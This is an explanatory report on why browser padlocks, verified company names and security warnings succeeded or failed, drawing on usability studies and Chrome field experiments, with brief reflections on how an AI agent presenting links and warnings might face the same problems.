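In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to carry out ordinary online banking tasks. Partway through, the researchers removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser window on the password page. All 63 participants whose actions they could verify still entered their passwords. No participant mentioned the missing signs when asked about difficulties with the task.

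People take more risks with an imaginary customer's money, and the participants who role-played with a test account behaved less securely overall than those using their own accounts. But 27 of the 63 participants were using their own accounts. With a group that small, the true share of customers who would have stopped could still be around one in ten, though it is unlikely to be anywhere near half.

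In the 2022 survey, by contrast, half of respondents would not commit to an order when the padlock was missing. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The bank's customers knew the site and had a job to finish, while the survey respondents were looking at an unknown shop and had just read a question about its trustworthiness. The bank had also taught its customers to check a personal image instead of the padlock. Fifteen years of advice about padlocks may also have had some effect. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspected that people think less about the padlock when they are really browsing, and that real shoppers would be more likely to continue without it.

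The padlock may still have affected behaviour on fake sites. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more participants clicked phishing links or entered passwords when HTTPS signs were present. In *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), a small study of smartphone users, no participant identified the fake website. One said they looked for HTTPS and did not usually examine the address, which could have revealed the fake.

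### How Chrome replaced the padlock

Google first tried to make the symbol clearer. While people were browsing in Chrome, Felt and colleagues asked them what the icon beside the address meant. Nearly all of the 733 people who answered about the green lock associated it with security, but only 40% mentioned the connection to the site. About 90% of all respondents were male, and many were technology enthusiasts, so typical users probably understood less.

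The team then tested eight shapes in five colours. No combination clearly won as a sign of a secure connection, although the lock and the shield did best. The team kept the lock, partly because people had already learned to look for it.

Felt and colleagues next tested short labels beside a green lock. "Encrypted" was more exact than "Secure", but 23% of respondents said they would feel "not at all safe" on a site labelled "Encrypted", compared with 12% for "Secure". "https" also did well, and the team preferred "Secure" because it was less technical. They did not intend the lock as a defence against phishing, but they chose a word that reassured people partly because it was vague, and a phishing site with a certificate would display it too. The team noted that people took the new signs to be about security in general.

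The icon's position may have added to the confusion. *New Site Security Indicators In Chrome*, an announcement by the Chrome Security Enamel team, described the new icons as a way to tell both how secure a connection was and whether a site was dangerous or deceptive. A user who had seen a danger sign beside the address could reasonably take a green lock in the same place to mean the site was safe.

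Google gradually switched from marking secure connections to marking insecure ones. *Moving towards a more secure web* (Emily Schechter, September 2016) announced that Chrome would label unencrypted pages as non-secure if they collected passwords or card details, as a first step towards labelling all unencrypted pages. Android Police reports that Chrome dropped the green colour and the word "Secure" in 2018 and tried a downward arrow in place of the lock in 2021.

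In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with the tune icon on computers and Android phones. On iPhones, where tapping the lock did nothing, Google removed it. Google gave two main reasons in a Chromium Blog post: HTTPS had become normal, and people still misunderstood the lock after the 2016 redesign. Google expected the new icon to look more clickable and not to imply that a site was trustworthy. The padlock still appears in the panel that the icon opens, next to the statement about the connection.

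Google also reported in the post that users in a trial of a neutral icon opened the panel more often and showed no sign of confusion. That fits the view that fewer people would be frightened away than the survey suggested. But Google did not say there whether people abandoned purchases, which was the main worry about honest shops.

### Two faults that an agent could repeat

The padlock became dangerous because people took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy, when it only showed that the connection was secure, and because impostors could get one for free. Either problem alone would have done much less harm. In 2015 people already misread the padlock, but few phishing sites had one. If everyone had understood it, its spread to phishing sites would not have mattered, because nobody would have used it to decide whether to trust a shop.

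The two faults need different remedies. Clearer wording might keep people from reading too much into the padlock, but a free certificate would still not be evidence that a site is honest. A sign of honesty has to depend on something that an impostor would struggle to get. Even then, it can fail if people don't notice it, as happened with verified company names in browsers.

An AI agent could repeat both faults if it checked a shop's certificate and then called the shop "secure". It has more room than an icon, so it could say that it had confirmed only the encryption. These studies tested browsers, so they don't show how users would interpret that sentence in an agent's answer. But Chrome's panel also described only the connection, and it still made people more willing to buy from the shop.

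## Why did showing a site's verified company name not stop impostors?

From about 2007 to 2019, the main browsers had an "EV indicator", which showed a company's legal name beside the web address if its site had an Extended Validation (EV) certificate. Impostors could get a padlock for free, but they could not easily get an EV certificate in a bank's name. The indicator still gave little protection because hardly anyone reacted when the name was missing. When Google hid the names from a random 1% of Chrome users in 2019, those users submitted forms and filled in card details as often as everyone else.

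### How a company's name reached the address bar

Before issuing an EV certificate, a certificate authority confirms that the company controls the domain, legally exists and has a physical presence, and that the applicants are authorized to act for it. This takes days or weeks and costs more than a basic certificate (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019, *The Web's Identity Crisis*). The certificate contains the company's legal name and place of registration, and most browsers displayed both.

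The rules for EV certificates come from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers. Under its guidelines, the certificates are mainly meant to tell users which legal entity they are dealing with, and secondarily to help fight phishing. They do not guarantee that the company obeys the law or is safe to deal with.

The defence against phishing depended on users noticing when the company name was missing. A criminal who copies PayPal's login page can get a padlock, but no certificate authority should give that criminal a certificate naming PayPal. A visitor to the copy would see a padlock but no company name. In theory, the visitor would remember that PayPal's real site shows a name, realise something was wrong and leave.

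To notice that a name was missing, people had to remember which sites normally showed one, because most sites never did. In Thompson and colleagues' data, only about 6% of page visits in Chrome were to sites with EV certificates. If 5% of links lead to fake shops, as in the padlock example, and 6% of real shops but no fake ones have a verified name, then a missing name raises the chance that a shop is fake from 5% to only about 5.3%. This calculation is rough because the 6% counts visits instead of sites. A missing name is strong evidence only to someone who knows that the real company's site always shows one.

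### What happened when Chrome hid the names

Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested the theory on people during their normal browsing. Chrome randomly assigned 1% of the users of its standard version to see only a padlock on EV sites, while another 1% continued to see the company name. Each group contained millions of browsers, and most of the data came from two weeks in January 2019.

The researchers measured actions that worry might make more or less common, such as closing the page or letting Chrome fill in a saved card.

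| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Offers to fill in a saved card that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per 100 page visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Page visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits on which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

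Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Time on the page differed by less than 1%, which was well within chance.

This study was large enough to rule out all but tiny effects of hiding the name on form submissions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.30 fewer submissions per 100 visits to 0.37 more. Even at the lower end, hiding the name would have prevented fewer than one in a hundred submissions. The result for saved cards is less precise, but it also gives no sign that people became more careful.

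People who saw a company name opened Chrome's information panel more than ten times as often as people who saw only a padlock. But they rarely did anything in the panel, and the two groups used its functions at similar rates per page visit. Some people who saw the name may have been curious about it, and others may have clicked it by accident because it took up more space than a padlock.

The researchers also tested each of the 20 most visited EV sites separately. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, one site still had fewer visits when the name was hidden, at 14.3 per user instead of 18.6. That could be a real effect on the company's customers, but the researchers could not adjust for how much each person browsed, so it might also reflect a difference between the groups.

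The experiment's biggest limitation is that it used genuine sites. Thompson and colleagues treat it as simulating a perfect copy at an address that looks the same as the real one, where the missing company name would be the only clue. But many impostors use a visibly wrong address, and a missing name might lead someone to check the address and spot the fake. The experiment could not measure how often this happens. It would also have missed some subtler signs of caution, such as entering a throwaway password.

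Many people also reach their bank through a bookmark or out of habit, and they have good reason to continue even if the company name is missing. People who had followed an unfamiliar link needed the indicator most. If they made up only a tiny share of visits, even a strong reaction from them would have changed the averages little. The experiment therefore shows that the name made almost no difference to ordinary browsing, but it is weaker evidence about people who already had reason to be suspicious.

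### What people looked at instead

Thompson and colleagues' surveys make it less likely that many users were quietly relying on the name. In one survey, 592 Americans saw a screenshot of PayPal's login page and 650 people in Britain saw HSBC's. Each screenshot included the company's name in the EV indicator. The country code beside it was correct for some people, missing for others, and Mexico's, Russia's or Brazil's for the rest. Users might see a wrong code if a criminal registered a company with the same name abroad.

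The wrong codes did not make people significantly less comfortable about logging in. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group noticed something odd about the code. One person who noticed the Mexican code on PayPal's page thought it "seems legit". People mostly said they felt comfortable because they knew the site, saw the padlock or liked the page's design. At most 2% of any group mentioned the EV certificate.

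Thompson and colleagues think the surveys overestimate the indicator's influence, even though respondents were not logging in to real accounts. They reason that asking people how comfortable they feel makes them look at a page more carefully than usual.

The company name even bothered some people. An older version of Apple's Safari browser showed the company name in place of the address, while a newer version showed the domain in green. A survey of 595 people found no significant difference in comfort between the two designs. But 13% of the Americans who saw the company name gave the missing address as a reason for discomfort, compared with 4% of those who saw the domain.

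Many people would have struggled to identify a site from its address anyway. In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google sign-in page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. That address belongs to TinyURL, a link-shortening service, because whoever controls tinyurl.com can put any words they like in front of it. When asked to identify the site, 85% said it was Google, and only 13% correctly identified it from the address.

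The survey compared Chrome's existing address bar with six layouts that used colour or spacing to draw attention to tinyurl.com. None made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. The most distinctive layout showed only the domain at the left of the bar. People who saw it were more likely to mention safety worries, but their overall comfort was similar. One respondent felt very comfortable because "the URL looks like a Google page should".

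A familiar page could have distracted people from the address. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (2020), Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues removed that distraction by showing 94 Americans only the text of web addresses and asking which site each belonged to. Participants correctly identified 93% of the real addresses but only 40% of the disguised ones.

Someone who looks for any familiar name in an address would accept most real addresses, because the company's name is usually part of the domain, but would also accept a fake like bank.com.acct.balanc.es, which belongs to whoever controls balanc.es. Only 16% of participants consistently looked for the site's full domain name. Yet 96% believed that their own methods protected them well enough, so most of them probably saw little need for help from a browser.

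The study used a small online sample, and the researchers discarded the answers of 26 other people who seemed to be using software or answering in bad faith. The disguised addresses were deliberately chosen to cover a variety of tricks, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often people spot real phishing links. Still, the study shows that many people cannot reliably work out a site's owner from its address, which is why browser makers wanted to show a plain company name.

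### When the verified name is correct but misleading

An impostor could fool even a user who always checked the company name. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payment company Stripe is registered in Delaware, but company names don't have to be unique across US states. Carroll then obtained an EV certificate for his company, and browsers displayed its name much as they displayed the real Stripe's. The legal fees and certificate cost $177, and the work took about an hour.

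The certificate included the state of registration, but users had to click several times to find it. Even then, they would have needed to know that Stripe was registered in Delaware, which few of its customers would know.

Another researcher, James Burton, obtained an EV certificate for a company named "Identity Verified". A browser would show those words beside the padlock, where users could easily mistake them for the browser's own judgement of the site, so the name could mislead people without imitating an existing company.

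The certificates in these cases were accurate. A company called Stripe, Inc did exist in Kentucky, and it controlled the domain. But customers want to know whether a site belongs to the Stripe they have heard of, and they can't tell that from the name alone. Both cases were demonstrations, so they do not show how often criminals used the method. Registering a company also leaves records that might help the police find a thief, which could deter some criminals even if the cost does not.

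The names could also make genuine sites look suspicious. The certificate for the personal finance site mint.com named its owner, Intuit Inc., and a Mint customer who had never heard of Intuit might have wondered why it was named. Shops that change hands have the same problem. If the retailer Next reopened Russell & Bromley's online shop, a new certificate might name Next. People who left every site whose legal name differed from its brand would reject many real shops. To avoid that, they would have to accept unfamiliar names, which would leave them with little protection from impostors.

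In the best-known early experiment, training did not help people use the verified company name to spot impostors. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested Internet Explorer 7's extended validation (EV) indicator with 27 people. Those without training did not notice the indicator and did no better than the control group. Those who read the browser's help file were more likely to judge both real and fake sites genuine.

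In one of the experiment's attacks, the phishing page contained a picture of a browser window, with its own address bar and security signs. A person who has just learned to look for a green bar can find one in the picture and feel reassured. That may be one reason training made people more trusting of fake sites, although 27 participants are too few to be confident about the effect.

### The case for showing names anyway

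By 2020 the major browsers had removed the EV indicator from the address bar. Chrome and Firefox moved the company name into a panel that users could click to open. Certificate issuers and others think browsers should make verified names visible again, and some of their arguments do not depend on stopping phishing.

The best of these arguments is about accountability. Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, interviewed 15 experts from both sides of the European debate over certificates. Supporters argue that verifying who owns a site makes online business more accountable. If a shop refuses a refund, the customer can use its legal name to file a complaint or take the company to court, even if they ignored the name when paying. This is a good reason to record who owns a site and make the information easy to find, but it does not require showing the name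 permanently beside the address.

Supporters can also argue that browsers designed the indicator badly, and two early studies described by Thompson and colleagues give this some support. Sobey and colleagues tested Firefox 3's indicator on 28 people, who did not notice it. Half noticed the researchers' own design, but only a few seemed to use it when making decisions. Biddle and colleagues found that a redesigned indicator made information easier to find and understand for 40 participants and increased their confidence, but the researchers did not test whether it helped them recognise a fake.

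In a later study, *Website Identity Notification* (2019), a prototype's simple notices about whether a site had a verified identity did help users distinguish real sites from potentially fraudulent ones. But some participants distrusted the notices and wrongly thought they could judge a site by its appearance. The study suggests that people can use identity information when the design makes it clear. Thompson and colleagues' field experiment is better evidence of what happens during normal browsing, but it tested only Chrome's design at the time.

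### The European Union brings the names back

The European Union has sided with the supporters. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires browser makers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates and to display the identity information in them "in a user-friendly manner". Issuers need approval from a national authority, which then supervises them. Websites can choose whether to get a certificate, and small browser companies have a five-year exemption.

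A comment in Mozilla's code for Firefox describes the certificate as essentially the EU's version of an EV certificate. The certificate gives a company's legal name and any official registration number. Someone could use the number to tell apart two companies called Stripe, Inc, but only if they knew the right number or had software that could look it up.

The security researcher Scott Helme had made the same comparison as a criticism before the law was adopted. In *What the QWAC*, he argued that the EU had forgotten how EV certificates failed, and that the law's supporters were the organisations that would profit from selling the new certificates. A group of certificate issuers called Google and Mozilla investors in Let's Encrypt, a competing issuer. Both sides may have had commercial motives, but those motives do not settle whether the certificates help users.

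Much of the dispute was over who decides which certificate authorities browsers must trust. A careless or dishonest authority can issue certificates that let someone intercept traffic to other people's sites. Critics feared that browsers would have to accept authorities chosen by governments and could not quickly remove them after a mistake. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against the plan in 2023.

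The final law lets browser makers choose how they secure connections and confirm who controls a domain. They can also take precautions against a certificate if they have well-founded concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the authorities. Dikshit and colleagues point out that several prominent criticisms were about drafts that differed from the final text.

The technical standard offers two ways to meet the requirement. *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* (Ristić, 2025) describes the simpler one as a single certificate that both secures the connection and names the site's owner. Its issuer must satisfy the browsers' own rules as well as the EU's. The other option uses two certificates, an ordinary one for the connection and a qualified one for the owner's identity, with a signed file linking them. This lets a browser show a company's name without trusting the issuer to secure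 the connection, but it means more work for website owners.

Browsers have started to prepare for the EU requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which lists the technical standards, applies from 6 January 2027. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) announced that Firefox 153, released on 21 July, verifies and displays the certificates. Mozilla enabled this on computers but not in Firefox for Android. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) still described the requirements as "upcoming". Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* change adapts Chrome's information panel to the new certificates, but only takes effect when a code setting is on.

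Many users may never see the new display. Mozilla's test code for Firefox looks for the indicator in a panel that opens when the user clicks an icon by the address. In Thompson and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no company name in the address bar opened Chrome's equivalent panel on only 0.02% of visits. Firefox users today may behave differently, but they would have to open the panel far more often for it to protect many people from impostors. It could still help someone who wants to find out who runs a site.

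Dikshit and colleagues report that few websites have adopted the certificates since the EU introduced them in 2014, and that they are mainly limited to financial services and uses outside the web. They also found that some of the checks on companies are similar to those for an EV certificate, while others may be weaker than those for a cheaper type of company certificate. They knew of no official guidelines for showing users the difference. If browsers used the same sign for all these certificates, users would again have to guess what it meant.

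### Warning about a suspicious site instead

Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings about suspicious sites over passive signs on good ones. For example, a browser could interrupt the user when a domain looks very similar to a popular one. The user would not have to notice a missing name or remember which companies normally show one.

They did not test such warnings, so this advice rests mainly on earlier research in which more people heeded active warnings when they were better designed. They also suggest using prominent parts of the browser to teach people about site identity, but their data gives little reason to expect this to work. Fewer than 5% of the users who could see company names opened the information panel during the experiment.

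An AI agent that put "Verified company: Stripe, Inc" beside a link would have the same problem, because different companies can share a name. If the agent left the line out for shops without a verified name, users would again have to notice that it was missing. The agent could instead state that it couldn't confirm the owner, but that statement would also appear beside many honest small shops, which have no verified company name either.

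## When do security warnings work, and when are they ignored?

Most people heed a browser warning if it interrupts them and is rarely wrong. In 2013, Firefox users turned back at about nine in ten warnings about phishing and malicious software. Chrome users dismissed 70% of warnings about certificates, which are often false alarms. Data from normal browsing shows that whether people heed a warning depends heavily on the warning, whereas many security experts had concluded from laboratory studies that people ignore warnings of every kind.

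### Stopping someone who is about to log in

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested phishing warnings on 60 people in Pittsburgh who thought the study was about online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter asked them to check their email, where a fake message threatened to cancel the order unless they clicked a link to a copy of the company's login page. Depending on their browser, participants saw one of three warnings or none.

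| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning worked no better than no warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and typing closed it. Six of the ten people in the passive-warning group missed it on at least one site because they were looking at the keyboard or the login form.

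Internet Explorer's active warning interrupted everyone who reached a fake page, but almost half of the group still entered their details. The warning looked like the browser's certificate warning, which many participants had seen on sites they trusted. Half of the group said they recognised it, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full and more likely to ignore it. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those". Another reasoned that the danger couldn't be serious if the browser still offered a way to continue.

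Participants saw warnings from the browser they already used, so Firefox users may have been more cautious to begin with. But the researchers found no difference in internet use between the groups, and the gap between 0 and 9 out of 20 is too large to attribute to chance.

The active warnings also protected some people who didn't understand them. Two participants closed the warning without reading it, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding that the site was broken. About a third of those who heeded a warning still believed that the emails came from Amazon and eBay, so they might well have trusted the next one.

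Certificate warnings did much worse in the laboratory. A browser shows one when it can't confirm that it has reached the right site over a secure connection. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has set up the server badly or let a certificate expire.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2009 experiment in which Sunshine and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people who were looking up information. On their bank's site, 90% of participants continued past the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, and 55% did so in Firefox 3. On a university library's site, where they had less to lose, the figures were only slightly higher, at 95% in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3. Firefox 3's warning was so hard to get past that some participants asked to switch browsers.

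### Twenty-five million warnings in normal use

Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did on their own computers. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013, reported by Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share data. The table gives each warning's click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
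| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's certificate warning. They ignored warnings far less often than participants in most laboratory studies, partly because browser makers had improved their warnings since the early studies. Being in a laboratory also makes people more likely to continue past a warning. When another team repeated Sunshine and colleagues' experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the 2007 banking study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants continued past a certificate warning, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did.

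Chrome users continued past 70.2% of certificate warnings, but that rate probably overstates how often the warnings failed, because some of those users were right to continue. A certificate warning is much weaker evidence of danger than a phishing or malware warning, and neither the browser nor the researchers could tell which certificate warnings came from real attacks. Google's list of phishing and malware sites contains very few mistakes, so nearly everyone who dismisses a warning based on it is taking a real risk.

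Differences between the browsers also inflated the gap. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Someone who kept returning to a badly configured site would add one dismissal to Firefox's figures and many to Chrome's. Chrome also completely blocked some sensitive sites, including PayPal's, when their certificates failed, and the 70.2% excludes those cases. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point difference. Their Firefox figure for certificate warnings is less certain than the others because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

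Some users still seemed to have stopped paying attention. Nearly half of those who continued past a Chrome certificate warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while a similar share of those who left decided within 3.5 seconds. Users dismissed warnings about the most common certificate error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates. They also dismissed the more common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but expired certificates may also surprise people because the site worked normally on their last visit.

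Technical skill did not make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, dismissed 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

People were also more willing to dismiss a warning about a site they knew. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014. Users ignored 25.4% of the warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those about sites they had not. In a survey by the same team, people said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malicious software, so the warning was probably a mistake, although criminals do break into reputable sites. Shoppers might apply the same reasoning to a clone of a shop whose brand they know, but the researchers did not test clones.

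People may be more likely to heed a warning when another source confirms it. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network triggered malware warnings on ABC News, YouTube and other popular sites. News outlets reported the problem and advised people to heed the warnings, and the share of Chrome's warnings that users clicked through fell from 15% to 8% during the episode.

### How Chrome got more people to turn back

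*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, reports a Google experiment on which features of a certificate warning changed people's behaviour. In August 2013, the team randomly assigned Chrome users to different versions of the warning and recorded 130,754 warnings. A close copy of Firefox's warning reduced the rate at which users continued past it from 67.9% to 56.1%. The team estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the difference in this rate between the two browsers.

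Some popular ideas for improving warnings made little difference. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light changed the share of people who clicked through by less than two percentage points. The copy of Firefox's warning required an extra click, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second.

The next redesign, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, had a much larger effect. It replaced the heading "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" with "Your connection is not private" and removed the technical terms from the main text. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". A month-long experiment in 2014 separated the effects of the wording and the design.

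| Version of the warning | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design in yellow | 53.3% |
| New text, new design in grey | 58.3% |

Google released the grey version to all Chrome users in August 2014. The share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so novelty was probably not the main reason for the increase.

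People understood Chrome's new warning only slightly better than the old one. The team collected 7,537 answers to short surveys that showed the text of different browsers' warnings. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking your email might let a hacker read the email (the correct answer) or put malicious software on your computer. With Chrome's new text, 49% answered correctly, up from 38% with the old text, but guessing would have produced 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if you ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% chose bank statements, while 65% thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their computer.

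### Is it enough to steer people to the safe choice?

Felt and colleagues had wanted people to understand the warning and treated obedience as second best. They also wanted to convince users to leave, and worried that hiding the link might trick or frustrate them into it instead. They found no complaints in Chrome's help forum from people who couldn't find the link, but they couldn't count those who gave up or switched to another browser.

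There is a good practical case for steering users toward the safe choice. Chrome users responded to half of all certificate warnings in about two seconds, which is too little time to learn how a network attack works. A prominent safe button helps people who don't read the warning. In a study by Egelman and colleagues, two participants thought the site was broken and did not give away their passwords. An explanation would not have helped them because they did not read the warning.

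However, steering turns people back whether or not the warning is right. Felt and colleagues could not separate real attacks from false alarms, so some of the extra people who turned back were probably leaving honest sites. Someone who understood the warning could choose better, perhaps continuing to a hobby site from their home connection but stopping if the same warning appeared for their bank on airport Wi-Fi. People in the survey thought an attack was more likely to succeed while they were paying bills than while watching films, which suggests that they already have some of this judgement.

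Steering users is therefore easiest to defend when warnings are almost always right, as with Google's list of phishing sites. When most warnings are wrong, the user's own knowledge may be the only way to correct them, and a design that discourages people from using that knowledge can do harm.

### What repetition does to attention

People respond less to something as they see it repeatedly. This is called habituation, and it begins quickly with security warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain scans and found that activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared.

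In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues put 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes while showing them 40 different warnings, four times each per day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed, for example with a red background or a short animation. As the warnings were repeated, participants' eyes settled on fewer points and their brain activity fell. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It fell more slowly for the polymorphic warnings.

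People don't normally see 160 warnings a day, so the team also ran a field experiment. They asked students to visit an app store on their own phones every weekday for three weeks and install and rank three apps each time. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told students to reject any app that could delete their photos, charge their credit card, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

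The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, and about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed rejected 76%.

Fading attention may be only part of the explanation. Students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, or become tired of looking for replacement apps. But both groups had these reasons to become careless, and the researchers assigned students to the groups at random. The 21-point difference is therefore good evidence that a warning's unchanging appearance was part of the problem, although changing the appearance only slowed the decline and didn't stop it.

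Habituation seems to matter less for modern browser warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports on a survey that asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they appeared. People gave many reasons for continuing or turning back, which varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that further progress would mean fixing many smaller misunderstandings.

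The frequency of warnings may explain why the two sets of results differ. Most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month, and the share they heeded held steady for months. The students saw almost five warnings a day, and their caution declined within three weeks. Nobody has tested the range between these rates closely enough to say at what frequency the decline begins.

*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) argues that repeating a warning users have already judged to be wrong makes them trust the browser less without making anyone safer. But if the browser remembers the decision to ignore a warning forever, it could make one mistake permanent. Eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember the decision.

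### Chrome's plan to warn about unencrypted sites

Google has put a lot of work into keeping one Chrome warning rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome 154, planned for October 2026, would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. More than a billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection were due to get the change earlier, in April 2026.

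A warning on every unencrypted page would have appeared on roughly one page visit in 50. To avoid that, the team decided that Chrome would not keep warning people about sites they visited regularly. They also exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because certificates for them are hard to get and an attacker would have to be on the same local network. They asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits to switch to HTTPS before the change.

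In a trial with a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. The announcement does not give the click-through rate, so it doesn't show whether people heeded these rare warnings. The warning would also not appear on a cloned shop with a free certificate.

### How many warnings would be right?

A detector that seems very accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if dangerous links are rare. Suppose that one link in 1,000 is malicious, and that an agent's detector flags 95% of malicious links and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 links, 100 are malicious and 99,900 are safe. The share of warnings that are right is:

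malicious links flagged ÷ (malicious links flagged + safe links flagged) = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of safe links makes a large difference.

| Per 100,000 links | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious links flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Safe links flagged | 999 | 100 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 9% | 49% |
| Average number of links per warning | 91 | 513 |

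Catching more malicious links would barely help. Even if the first detector caught all 100 malicious links, only 9.1% of its warnings would be correct, because it would still raise 999 false alarms. For nine in ten warnings to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 9,500 safe links.

Someone who receives 20 links a day would see a warning from the first detector every four or five days, much less often than in the app store experiment. But a correct warning would appear only about once every seven or eight weeks, with around ten false alarms for each one. By then, the user would have had good reason to stop believing the warnings. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, a warning would appear about once a month and be right about half the time.

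How often a warning is correct also depends on what the user is asking for. If one shop link in 20 is dangerous, as in the padlock example, the detector with 1% false alarms would be right in 83% of its warnings. An agent could reasonably warn more readily about an unfamiliar shop than about a page it cites for a recipe, even if the detector gives both the same score.

A stricter detector might protect more people even if it misses more malicious links. If a detector caught only 60 of the 100 malicious links but flagged just 10 of the 99,900 safe ones, about 86% of its warnings would be right. If people heeded those warnings as often as Chrome users heeded phishing warnings in 2013, the warnings would keep them from opening about 49 of the malicious links. The original detector catches 95, but if people heeded its warnings only as often as Chrome's old certificate warnings, they would avoid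 only about 28 because of a warning.

This comparison assumes that people heeded phishing warnings more often because of their accuracy, but the two warnings also differed in design. It also leaves out the people who follow a link the stricter detector missed and so get no warning. Still, it shows why an agent's developer should not judge a detector only by how many bad links it catches. There is no established limit on how often an agent may warn. The browser evidence favours warnings that are rare and usually right, and gives little support to putting a reminder to check the links below every answer. Such a reminder looks the same each time and appears whether the links are safe or dangerous.

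### A warning inside a chat answer

None of these experiments tested a warning written inside a chat answer. The successful browser warnings covered the whole page and made the user choose before continuing. A sentence in an answer resembles Internet Explorer's passive box more than Firefox's warning page, because the user can click the link without reading it. A chat app could make the user confirm before opening a suspicious link, which would be closer to what the browser studies tested.

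An agent that warns about a link it supplies sends a mixed message. In Egelman and colleagues' experiment, one person took the option to continue past the warning as a sign that the danger was small, and a user could easily draw the same conclusion from a link the agent chose to include. Whether to include the link at all is a separate decision.

An agent can give a specific reason for its suspicion and suggest another site. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings that explained a particular threat may have led fewer people to continue than vague ones did. New wording in Chrome's warnings had almost no effect by itself, but those users were trying to reach a page and had no reason to expect any text. Someone who asked an agent a question is waiting to read the reply, so wording could matter more there. Testing this would require showing people the same risky link with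 different warnings and counting how many open it.

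## How do people react to an AI's citations and stated confidence?

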